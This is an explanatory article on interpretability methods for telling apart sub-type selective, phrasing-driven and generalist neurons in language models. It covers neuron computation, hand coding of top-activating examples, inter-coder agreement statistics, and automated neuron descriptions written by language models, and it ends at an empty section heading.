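# Telling sub-type selective, phrasing-driven and generalist neurons apart in language models: criteria and pitfalls

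## What the three labels claim about a neuron

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Interpretability is the study of what such a network computes, and the smallest part its researchers commonly study is the neuron. A mid-sized model has several hundred thousand neurons. Many studies start from a set of prompts that share a theme, such as medical questions. The researcher records which neurons respond strongly, reads the texts with the strongest responses, and names each neuron.

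Labels for neurons tend to fall into three kinds. A *sub-type selective neuron* responds much more to one sub-type of the theme, such as questions about dosage, than to the others, regardless of wording. A *lexical-phrasing neuron* responds to a word, phrase or sentence template, regardless of sub-type. A *generalist neuron* responds about equally to all the sub-types, and perhaps to text outside the theme. Each label goes beyond the observations behind it because it implies how the neuron would respond to untested prompts.

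### What a neuron computes

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, keep a running vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Layer after layer, two kinds of block add to it: attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks (also called feed-forward blocks) process the vector at the token itself. The neurons sit in the hidden layer of the MLP block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the calculation. The neuron multiplies the incoming vector x by its input weights w_in, number by number, and adds up the products; the sum is large when x points in much the same direction as the weights. A nonlinear function g, which typically flattens negative sums to zero or close to it, turns that sum into the activation, a single number for that token. The block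 then scales the neuron's output weights w_out, a vector again, by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream:

a = g(x · w_in)

contribution to the residual stream = a × w_out

All three labels describe which text a neuron responds to. This is determined by the neuron's input weights, while its output weights determine how that response affects the model's prediction.

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" for any single dimension of any component's output. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for the values that come out of the nonlinearity, because these are more likely to have individual meanings. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the axes of the hidden layer and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing the output, so no single axis would have a particular meaning. A nonlinearity that acts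 on each value separately removes that freedom.

Recent models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo use a gated version of the block, in which each neuron has a second set of input weights, w_gate. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation for a common variant as

a = Swish(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

where Swish is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Suppose the gate product is 4. If the other product is 3, the activation is about 11.8, and the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream. If the other product is −3, the activation is about −11.8, and the neuron subtracts the same vector. One neuron can therefore respond strongly to two kinds of text and push the prediction in opposite directions.

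That is why some researchers read the two poles, the positive and the negative activations, separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat every gated neuron as two features, one per sign. They argue that, at high activations, one pole corresponds to the sum of the two input vectors and the other to their difference, and that these directions are nearly orthogonal. The two poles need not share a theme. A researcher who sorts texts by absolute activation would get a single list that mixes the poles, and one who averages over a prompt set might see the poles cancel and overlook the neuron. Which pole is called positive is arbitrary, since reversing both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze point out.

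A neuron has a separate activation at each token, so researchers usually reduce a text to one figure, often its highest activation. To find the neuron's top-activating examples, they run a large collection of texts through the model, rank the texts by this figure and take those at the top (or, for the negative pole, those at the bottom). *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) draws its examples from 2 million tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. The examples can only show what is in the collection, and Sajjad and colleagues warn that a neuron may represent something absent from it.

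### How the response should vary under each label

In the earlier example of medical questions, the sub-types are dosage, symptoms and side effects, and a researcher could word each question in several ways. The three labels give different predictions for how the neuron responds when only the sub-type or only the wording changes.

| Label | New sub-type, same phrasing | Same sub-type, new phrasing | Unrelated text |
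|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-type selective (on its preferred sub-type) | Response drops sharply | Response holds | Usually weak, though the label does not require it |
| Lexical-phrasing | Response holds | Response drops sharply | Strong wherever the phrase occurs |
| Generalist | Response holds | Response holds | Weak if the neuron follows the theme, strong if it is broader |

A lexical-phrasing neuron can look like a generalist or a sub-type selective neuron. If every prompt opens with "What should a patient know about", a neuron that responds to that opening will be equally active on dosage, symptoms and side effects, and will look like a generalist. If only the dosage prompts open with "How many", a neuron that responds to "How many" will look selective for dosage. In both cases the phrasing is a confound, and more prompts from the same templates won't reveal it. The researcher has to vary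 sub-type and phrasing separately.

The last column matters most for the generalist label. Some neurons are active on a large share of all text and respond equally to every medical sub-type only because they respond equally to everything. Without unrelated text for comparison, the researcher cannot tell such a neuron from one that responds specifically to medical text.

Wording and subject are also hard to separate in borderline cases. Questions about dosage tend to contain "milligrams", so a neuron that responds to that word will respond to many questions in that sub-type. By the definitions above, it is still a lexical-phrasing neuron if it is inactive on "Is half a tablet enough for a child?" and active on a sentence about milligrams of salt in seawater.

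Real neurons often fall between the patterns. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists neurons that contribute when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Among those grouped under "capital", one is described as "English-specific" and another as "multilingual". The first seems to depend on the word's form as well as its meaning, while the second comes closer to depending on meaning alone. Another neuron is described as responding to the word "is" when the text refers to state capitals, so neither a purely lexical nor a purely thematic label would fit. These descriptions are hypotheses written by a language model, and an automatic procedure kept the ones that best predicted the neuron's activations.

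The same list shows that a label is relative to the theme. One neuron is described as "various Texas locations". It would count as a generalist in a study of Texan cities but as selective for one state in a study of American places, even though its behaviour is the same in both. The label "generalist" is therefore not very informative unless the report also names the theme and its sub-types.

### Neighbouring terms in the literature

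The three names are descriptive and not standard terms. Published schemes overlap with them without matching them as a set.

Sajjad and colleagues use "concept neurons" for neurons that follow a subject, and "focused neurons" for individual ones that have learned a single concept. But their idea of a concept is wider than a theme. It may be lexical (words that end in "-ed"), morphological (gerunds) or semantic (names of cities), so a "concept neuron" in their sense could carry any of the three labels. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses "context neurons" for neurons that are active on a particular kind of text, such as text in languages other than English. Other authors use the term "domain neurons".

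Terms for neurons that respond to wording are more precise. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, a unigram neuron responds to a single word or word fragment and, with few exceptions, to no other token. Unigram neurons were the most common type in that study and were mostly in the first two layers. A subclass, alphabet neurons, responds most to the token for a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it, so responses can be graded even within one label. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, describe n-gram neurons, where an n-gram is a short run of tokens. Neither term quite covers a neuron that responds to a sentence template with changing words in its slots, the case that themed prompt sets are most likely to produce.

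The closest counterpart to the contrast between generalist and selective neurons is found in work on multilingual models. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) separates language-shared neurons, which are active across all the languages studied, from language-exclusive neurons, which belong to only one. If the languages are treated as sub-types, the shared neurons are generalists. The term "dense" is less closely related, since it refers to units that are active on a large share of tokens, regardless of theme.

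*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) has separate categories for meaning and form. It uses a language model to sort learned features (a different unit from neurons) into semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related and other, with "lexical" defined as "based on surface form". The model's input is only the 20 tokens that activate a feature most, each with five tokens of context. The scheme doesn't compare phrasings, so a feature that responds to a phrase common in one subject could be labelled either semantic or lexical.

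Nobody knows in general how often phrasing is the true explanation, but it is not rare. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) classifies groups of neurons that jointly support a behaviour, and finds lexical behaviours, such as completing the phrase "make up", in 42.3% of the groups and topic-related ones in 9.0%. These figures describe groups rather than single neurons, and a language model assigned the classes, but they are still a reason to rule out phrasing before accepting a thematic label.

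### Neurons with several meanings

Using any of the three labels assumes that a neuron responds to one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated, such as dosage questions and chess notation. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more properties of text to represent than it has neurons, so it represents them as combinations of neurons, and each neuron takes part in several. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes small artificial models in which the most frequent and important properties have dedicated neurons and rarer properties increasingly share neurons. If large models follow the same pattern, a broad theme like medicine is more likely to have its own neuron than a narrow sub-type is. It may also be possible to separate the several meanings within one neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues split a neuron's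 weights into component directions, and when they removed one component, the neuron stopped responding to the matching text but kept its other responses.

Many researchers have responded by studying features instead of neurons. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to re-express a model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at any one token. They hope each feature will have one meaning where a neuron has several.

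Arora and colleagues give the main recent reason for staying with neurons. They asked how many units a language model needs for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after a given subject. Using Llama 3.1 8B and four sentence templates, they ranked the units by their estimated contribution to the right choice, kept the top ones, and replaced the rest with their average activation. If the selection is good, the model should still prefer the right verb, and it should lose that preference when the selected units are replaced instead. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP block, where the output weights have already mixed the neurons together. Selecting from the neuron activations themselves made the selections about 100 times smaller, but they were still larger than selections of SAE features. When the team also switched to a better method for estimating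 contributions, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests, and the task needed about as few neurons as SAE features.

This result shows that a few neurons account for a behaviour on one grammatical task with rigid templates, but not whether a person could name a meaning for each neuron. In the Dallas example, the method returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 by hand because their descriptions were particularly meaningful. How many neurons have a single meaning is still disputed, though Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons at their strongest activations are about as interpretable as learned features.

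### What a wrong label costs

A team might find a neuron that is active on all its prompts about symptoms, name it the symptom neuron, and use it to flag medical conversations. If the neuron actually responds to the phrase "What are the symptoms of", the team will miss a user who writes "my chest hurts when I climb the stairs" and will wrongly flag "What are the symptoms of a failing gearbox?" The team won't notice these errors in testing if its test prompts all use that phrase. A researcher who counts such neurons as sub-type selective will also wrongly report that the model separates dosage from symptoms internally, when the neurons were responding to differences in how the prompts were worded.

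Shabalin and Piotrowski document a related mismatch, in which the suspect label names a phrase rather than a theme. They took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and, for each, looked for neurons whose activation separated text containing the phrase from text without it. The neurons did this almost perfectly, with a mean AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the chance that a random text with the phrase scores higher than a random text without it. On that evidence, each neuron could have been named after its phrase. But when the researchers looked at the text that activated each neuron most in a large web collection, close to 0% of it contained the phrase. For the features of transcoders, which are learned stand-ins for an MLP block that resemble SAEs, the figure was 75.6%. Their explanation is that a unit can track something merely correlated with the phrase and represent a different concept where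 its activation is most extreme.

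## Reading the strongest examples by hand, and how far readers agree

The most direct way to label a neuron is to read its top-activating examples and decide what they share. This is a form of thematic coding, which social scientists use to sort interviews or news articles into themes. They call the reader a coder. The method needs no special tools and can reveal patterns that nobody had thought to test for, but the label depends on the reader as well as the neuron.

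For the medical example, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a corpus, the collection of texts to run through the model. It could be the medical prompts themselves, general web text, or both.
2. Rank the texts by the neuron's activation, with a separate list for each pole.
3. Read the texts at the top of the list, often 20 or 25 of them, and note the token at which the activation peaks.
4. Name a pattern, and record which texts fit it and which don't.
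5. Assign a label: sub-type selective, lexical-phrasing or generalist.

Describing the pattern in a neuron's strongest examples and labelling the neuron are separate judgements. Two readers can both write "asks how much medicine to take" and still disagree about whether the neuron responds to the dosage sub-type or to the words "how much".

### An early study of 160 neurons

Geva, Schuster and colleagues' *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) is an old study, but it followed these steps closely enough to be a good example of the method. It used a language model with 247 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia text. The model's neurons output zero for any negative sum, so each has only a positive pole to read. The team wanted to show that an MLP block works like a memory, in which a neuron's input weights detect a pattern in the text and its output weights favour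 words likely to come next. Ferrando and colleagues repeat this account in their survey, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returns to it.

The researchers drew 10 neurons at random from each of the model's 16 layers, for a total of 160 out of 65,536. They used every beginning of every sentence in the training data as a text, so a three-word sentence supplied its first word, its first two words and the whole sentence. For each neuron, they ranked these beginnings by the activation at the last token and kept the top 25.

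Graduate students in natural language processing read the lists, one student per neuron. A pattern counted only if at least three of the 25 texts showed it, because three matches would be unlikely in sentences drawn at random. The student described each pattern, marked the texts that fit it, and labeled it "shallow" if it was a recurring run of words or "semantic" if it was a recurring topic. One text could fit several patterns.

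The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fit at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, often because the texts ended in the same word, while semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. A neuron in layer 1 responded to texts ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to texts about television shows with no obvious wording in common. A neuron in layer 6 responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", so the student labelled it both shallow and semantic.

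A shallow pattern corresponds to the lexical-phrasing label. "Semantic" covers both sub-type selective and generalist neurons, because the study did not divide any theme into sub-types. Its results therefore show where in this model wording mattered most, but not how many neurons preferred one sub-type.

The researchers also tested the difference between layers without relying on readers. They took 1,600 neurons, 100 per layer, and removed one token (the first, the last or a random one) from each neuron's top 50 texts. Removing the last token affected the activation more than removing the first, but had less effect in the upper layers. This supports the students' finding that neurons in the lower layers depend heavily on the final word. The results are averages over a layer, so they are weaker evidence about any single neuron. The test could also miss phrasing that spans several words. For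 example, a neuron that responds to "What are the symptoms of" may lose little activation when one word is removed.

### How a coder can go wrong

Only one student read each neuron's texts, so the study provides no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. The one complete list printed in the paper, for a neuron in layer 5, gives some idea. Of its 25 texts, 21 end in "press", some in the sense of pushing a button and some in the sense of journalists. The student recorded the word as a shallow pattern and "Press/news related" as a semantic pattern found in four texts. Those four include "Groening told the press", but not a text in which game developers "told gaming press" or the two that end in "post-game press" and "post-match press". A second reader could easily have counted seven. Two of the three texts that fit neither pattern end in "switched", a repetition excluded by the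 three-text rule.

The students also made up their categories as they read. Any 25 texts have many things in common, and a reader who hasn't said beforehand what would count as a match will usually find one. Lei (2025) raises this objection in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, a set of seminar slides named after the paper, and points to the human tendency to see patterns in noise. Geva and colleagues argued that three matches would rarely occur by chance, but they did not report checking this by giving their readers random texts. Researchers studying the language model BERT later did run such a check. Invented categories can also drift, so that by the fortieth neuron a reader may be using "medical" more narrowly than at the start.

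A coder who knows that the neurons came from a search for medical responses will tend to read an ambiguous list as medical. The image-model study *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recruited 16 people other than its authors to judge whether features and neurons were interpretable, to reduce the effect of the authors' expectations.

Other errors come from the labels available to the coder. A coder who may assign only one label to a polysemantic neuron will probably name the largest group of texts and ignore the rest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) inspected a random sample of 50 neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet by hand and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The older study's average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also suggests polysemanticity, although some of those patterns overlapped, as the "press" example shows.

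Even a perfect reading of the top examples covers very little of what a neuron does. The Wikipedia study ranked over 100 million texts, one ending at each token of the training text, so the top 25 were at most one text in four million. Suppose a neuron is moderately active on all medical questions and most active on questions about overdoses. All its top examples would concern overdoses, and a coder would call it sub-type selective when it is a generalist. It is also hard to extend the reading to every text on which the neuron is "active", because neurons have no common scale. Lei notes that some reach activations of 200 while others stay between −1 and 1.

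### Measuring agreement

A researcher can find out how much a label depends on the reader by having two coders label the same neurons independently. In this invented case, coders A and B have each sorted 50 neurons:

| | B: generalist | B: selective | B: phrasing | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: generalist | 30 | 4 | 2 | 36 |
| A: selective | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| A: phrasing | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
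| Total for B | 35 | 9 | 6 | 50 |

The coders agree on the 38 neurons along the diagonal, or 76%. But both call most neurons generalists, so they would often agree even if each handed out labels at random in the same proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow written rules of behaviour, gives the usual formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Coder A uses "generalist" for 72% of the neurons and coder B for 70%, so by chance both would use it for 0.72 × 0.70, or 50.4%. The same calculation gives 3.2% for "selective" and 1.2% for "phrasing". Chance agreement is therefore about 55%, and

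κ = (0.76 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548) ≈ 0.47

The coders' agreement, corrected for chance, was a little under 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a common scale described in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

The overall figure does not show which labels the coders disagreed on most. Agreement on one label is twice the number of neurons to which both coders gave it, divided by the sum of the two coders' counts for that label. This gives 0.85 (60/71) for "generalist", but only 0.56 (10/18) for "selective" and 0.55 (6/11) for "phrasing". A study that draws conclusions about selective neurons should report the 0.56, since the overall 76% comes mostly from neurons that both coders labelled "generalist".

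Kappa is hard to interpret when one label is very common. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two annotators agreed 98.99% of the time on whether a rare tag applied, yet kappa was close to zero. *SpecEval* attributes its own low values to the same problem, since most of the responses its raters judged were compliant. In such cases, a low kappa mainly means that the sample had too few instances of the rare label to test whether coders can recognise it.

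Small samples also make agreement estimates uncertain. For the 50 invented neurons, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) reports an interval for each of its agreement figures, and a neuron study can easily do the same.

A related measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025), in *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, chose it because it can handle any number of coders, missing labels, and ratings on a scale as well as categories. For the 50 neurons it also comes to 0.47. According to *muPRL* (2024), a software-testing study, Krippendorff proposed rejecting data if the confidence interval for alpha falls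 below 0.667 and relying on values above 0.800. The invented labels would fail that test.

### What coders achieve on other material

Studies in which people code interviews, posts and news articles give some idea of how closely careful readers can agree. They do not measure the reliability of neuron coding, because someone coding a neuron has to find what a list of texts has in common, while someone coding interviews usually judges one passage at a time.

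Agreement can be very low when coders invent their own labels. Parfenova and colleagues asked three experts in qualitative research to write a short label for each of 15 sentences, and later to rate one another's labels and those of six language models. They report an alpha of 0.2. This is only a rough indication, because it is unclear from their description whether the figure covers the labels or the ratings, and whether it includes the models.

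For a sentence about asking a voice assistant what the weather is like, the reference label was "weather", but the experts wrote "functional usage", "device feature" and "voice command". All of these are defensible, but they differ in how abstract they are. Someone coding a neuron also has to choose how abstract to make the label. The same list of texts might support "tablets per day", "dosage" or "medicine", and that choice could decide whether the neuron is classed as phrasing-driven, sub-type selective or generalist.

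A codebook, which defines each category in writing before coding starts, gives coders a common level of abstraction but doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), two researchers used one to look for seven frames, or ways of presenting an issue, in 100 news articles. Their kappa averaged 0.57 in the first round and reached 0.84 after they discussed their disagreements and independently recoded the articles involved. In *muPRL*, researchers sorted posts about programming faults, and their alpha rose from 0.546 to 0.926 after the coders of each post met to resolve conflicts. Figures obtained after discussion reflect the coders' ability to settle their differences, so the earlier figures are a better guide to what a new reader would make of the same text.

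Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *r/ADHD*, avoided this problem by testing agreement on new material. Three researchers developed a codebook from 60 forum posts about managing time with attention-deficit disorder. They then ran three rounds of tests, each on 30 new posts, and clarified, merged or dropped codes that did not work. In the last round, alpha among the three was 0.88 for themes describing a difficulty and 0.80 for those describing a strategy.

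When the researchers added a language model as a fourth coder, alpha fell to 0.81 and 0.72. Half of the pairs among the four coders are still pairs of humans, so agreement between a human and the model must be lower than these figures; I estimate roughly 0.74 and 0.64. Rare categories were a problem here too, and only four of the 14 themes occurred often enough in the 30 posts for the researchers to report a separate figure.

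*Credibility Matters* (Kropiunig, Kremer and Haslhofer, 2026) reports a wider gap between people and models. Two researchers decided which of 36 themes applied to each of 120 interview segments. Alpha was 0.78 between the two researchers, and 0.55 and 0.59 between each of them and the model-assisted coding. These figures need caution because the paper also gives the researchers' plain agreement as 82%. For yes-or-no decisions like these, 82% agreement cannot produce an alpha above about 0.64, so the 82% and the 0.78 must come from different calculations.

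### What interpretability studies report

No published study seems to report how far people agree when they sort a language model's neurons into categories like the three discussed here. *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.865, but this measures agreement between one person and ChatGPT on tagging 690 reviews. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) reports agreement among three people who described each neuron in image models from its top-activating images. It uses BERTScore, an automatic estimate of how similar two sentences are in meaning, but two descriptions can score as similar and still imply different labels.

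The closest study looks at SAE features rather than neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, two graduate students in computational linguistics independently sorted 500 features into five categories, including semantic and lexical. They agreed on 86%, but without a kappa or the size of each category, it is unclear how much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

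The paper reports that readers most often confused semantic with prediction-related features, and that this confusion made up 8% of the disagreements. That can't be right, because five categories form ten possible pairs, so the most common confusion must make up at least 10% of the disagreements. Perhaps the figure is 8% of all features. Either way, the students confused semantic with lexical features less often than with prediction-related ones, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to separate theme from phrasing by reading.

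Other results suggest that agreement depends heavily on the question asked. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers experienced with SAEs independently judged 40 features. Their kappa was 0.83 on whether a proposed explanation was plausible, but 0.58 on which relation label to assign. Annotators for *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reached 0.8 on the quality of a description, but only 0.46 on whether a proposed experiment fully tested the hypothesis behind it.

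Agreement between readers differs most sharply from task to task in *From Directions to Regions* (2026). When people labelled 58 directions in a model's activation space, the mean kappa was 0.29, which the paper calls moderate but is only fair on the usual scale. In another task, three people without expert knowledge agreed perfectly when labelling 29 regions of that space.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used no labels. Readers had to spot the text that did not belong among others that activated the same feature. Two readers' success rates correlated at 0.87 across 40 features. So people can agree on which features have a recognisable pattern, though they might give that pattern different names.

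Raters can agree much less when they give graded ratings. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine evaluators rated the output of an interpretability method on qualities such as faithfulness and specificity, and alpha averaged 0.02. The paper attributes this to raters with different expertise using the scale differently, and notes that 78% of the ratings were within one point of each other. But scores will also be close together if most raters give everything a middling score, and such scores don't separate good explanations from bad ones.

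Judging by these results, coders will probably be more consistent when they check a stated label against a list of texts than when they have to come up with the label. That is a reason to have one person propose patterns and others test them.

### Making the labels more reliable

A codebook for neurons needs rules for borderline cases before coding starts. For example, coders might assign "phrasing" if most of the texts share a word or template but come from several sub-types, and "selective" if they come from one sub-type but have no wording in common. If the texts share both a sub-type and wording, coders cannot tell from reading which label fits, so they need the option "undecided". They also need a fourth option, "mixed", for neurons with several unrelated patterns. Recording the patterns and the matching texts before choosing a label, as the students in the Wikipedia study did, also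 lets another researcher apply different definitions without rereading everything.

Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, make a similar recommendation for interviews. They argue that a body of text has no single correct set of themes, because the themes depend on what the analyst is looking for. They therefore ask analysts to justify every code in writing and link it to the passage behind it. The argument applies only partly to neurons, because researchers choose how to divide medicine into sub-types but not whether a neuron still responds to a reworded question.

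At least two coders should label the neurons without seeing each other's labels, and ideally without knowing the hypothesis or the prompts that led to each neuron. They should calculate agreement before they discuss anything. The sample also needs enough neurons of the rarer types. In the invented example, the coders used "phrasing" for only eight different neurons between them, too few to show whether they can recognise a phrasing-driven neuron. Adding neurons from the early layers, where shallow patterns dominated in the Wikipedia study, would probably help.

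Random lists show how often coders name a pattern when no neuron selected the texts. The researcher makes each list from 25 randomly drawn texts, presents it as a neuron's top-activating examples, and mixes it in with the real lists. If coders name a pattern in a third of the random lists, naming one in a real list is weak evidence about the neuron. The random texts should come from the same corpus as the real ones. If that corpus consists of medical prompts, coders will correctly write "medical questions" for every random list, so the same description of a real list is not evidence of what the neuron responds to.

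To learn what activates a neuron less strongly, coders can read texts from its whole activation range. For example, they can take ten texts from the top, ten from the middle, ten from the low end and ten on which the neuron is inactive, then shuffle them and hide the activations. The coder then uses the proposed label to predict which texts activate the neuron. This would reveal a neuron that is most active on overdoses but responds to all medical questions, because many of the mid-range texts would be about symptoms and side effects.

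*Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of image models, used crowd workers' judgments of neuron descriptions to estimate how well each description correlated with the neuron's activation. Descriptions with a correlation of 0.25 or higher were marked green, the best grade, so even a description with the best grade may follow the activation only loosely.

Reading the lists by hand is slow but feasible. The two graduate students who sorted 500 features spent about 40 hours each, or about five minutes per feature. At that rate, a coder could read the lists for 160 neurons and an equal number of random lists in about 26 hours. Untrained readers may need longer. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took an average of 25 minutes to work through two features of an image model, even with a simplified scale.

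None of these measures guarantees a correct label, because two coders can agree and both be wrong. If every prompt in the corpus opens with the same words, both may write "generalist" for a neuron that responds only to that opening, and they could agree perfectly across a set of such neurons. Reading random lists from the same prompts would show them that the evidence is weak, but not that the phrasing is responsible. Readers may also share preferences that have little to do with accuracy. Parfenova and colleagues found that other experts often rated human labels higher than the reference label, even when the human labels differed from it.

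If each neuron has one correct label, disagreement between coders sets a minimum number of errors. Coders A and B disagreed on 12 of the 50 neurons, and at least one of them was wrong each time, so at least 12 of their 100 labels are errors. The table doesn't set a maximum, because both coders could also be wrong about any of the 38 neurons they agreed on.

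## Reading by language models, and how broad one theme may be

At five minutes per neuron, one person would need about 25,600 hours to read the top-activating examples for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 307,200 neurons. Researchers therefore often have a second language model read the examples and write a description of each neuron. They then score the description by how well it predicts the neuron's activations on other text. A good score is evidence that the description holds beyond the examples it was based on, which agreement between coders can't show.

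### Scoring a description by what it predicts

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) set the pattern for later methods. GPT-4 read texts together with a GPT-2 XL neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short description of the neuron. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on some other texts. The score was mainly the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

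More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most descriptions predicted activation poorly. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites the result that the descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Half of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, because the share of variation is the square of the correlation.

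A low correlation does not show whether a description is too broad or too narrow. Suppose a test sample has 100 tokens, six of which name towns, and two of those are "Rolla". The correlation is about 0.57 if the neuron is active only on "Rolla" and the description is "names of towns", and it is the same if the neuron is active on all six towns and the description is "the word Rolla". If "Rolla" were the only town in the sample, both descriptions would score a perfect 1 for either neuron. This can easily happen when the test texts come from the neuron's top-activating examples.

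Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's descriptions more strictly, treating each as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. They also intervened on the neurons to see whether the model's use of the concept changed. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the model's use of the concepts named. Ordinary text contains few near misses, such as a sentence about milligrams of salt in seawater, so a poor description can still score well on it.

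### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description of a polysemantic neuron tends to be vague or incomplete. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, proposed a method that allows several concepts per unit. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, do the same for neurons in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the text segments that activate the neuron most, with the activating tokens marked, and writes broad descriptions that keep every plausible cue.
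2. GPT-4o splits these descriptions into atomic conditions, each a complete sentence such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'."
3. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering algorithm groups neighbouring sentences, and the sentence nearest the centre of each group represents one meaning.
4. GPT-4o rewrites that sentence in up to five rounds, with the earlier versions and their scores in view. Each round produces eight candidates, and the best scorer survives.

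The score is again a correlation, this time between the real activations on held-out text and those that a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned for this task, predicts from the description. The researchers applied the method to 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models, using chat logs and web text. The table gives the range of the four layer averages.

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
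|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.48–5.53 | 0.334–0.464 | 0.390–0.516 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.22–2.49 | 0.452–0.600 | 0.550–0.663 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.26–2.42 | 0.461–0.489 | 0.562–0.589 |

Rewriting raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Some of that gain may be luck, because the procedure picks the best of many candidates and the paper describes no separate test set for the final figure. The best layer average, 0.663, corresponds to only 44% of the variation. The scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because the test texts and the predicting model differ.

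The count of about five meanings in Llama needs more caution than the scores. The researchers chose the neurons that were active most often, which probably respond to more kinds of text than typical neurons. The method also counts groups of sentences about the neuron, not groups of texts that activate it, so the count can rise if GPT-4o lists more conditions, even when the neuron is no different. The paper does not explain why Llama's neurons have twice as many meanings as the other two models' neurons.

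One of NeuronScope's examples shows how counting a neuron's meanings can mislead. An earlier automatic method gave neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama one description, names of US cities in contexts such as universities. NeuronScope found three meanings: the token "Rolla", names of towns known for an institution or event, and names of any populated place in the world. But Rolla is a university town, and university towns are populated places, so these could be three guesses at the breadth of one response. The guesses closely match the three labels. A neuron that responds only to "Rolla" is phrasing-driven, one that prefers university towns is sub-type selective, and one that responds to all towns is a generalist. Finding out which guess is right would require testing the neuron on text about other towns, with and without universities.

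Neuron 8893 in the same layer ended up with six descriptions, including the "#" that starts a comment in Python, the "+" that marks added lines in a record of code changes, unfinished code and faulty code. All six concern programming, so a reader with a category for code would probably have recorded one meaning. GPT-4o's initial descriptions also included words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", which are missing from the final six, so the method can lose a meaning as well as split one meaning into several.

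The description of neuron 8893 that mentions oddly placed double curly brackets is probably a mistake. In the paper's other examples, GPT-4o quotes excerpts with double curly brackets around the activating token, which suggests that the brackets were added to highlight it. GPT-4o seems to have described them as part of the text, and five rounds of rewriting did not remove the error. A researcher can catch this by running the neuron on text that does contain double curly brackets, or by repeating the description step with a different kind of highlighting.

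### The case for one main job

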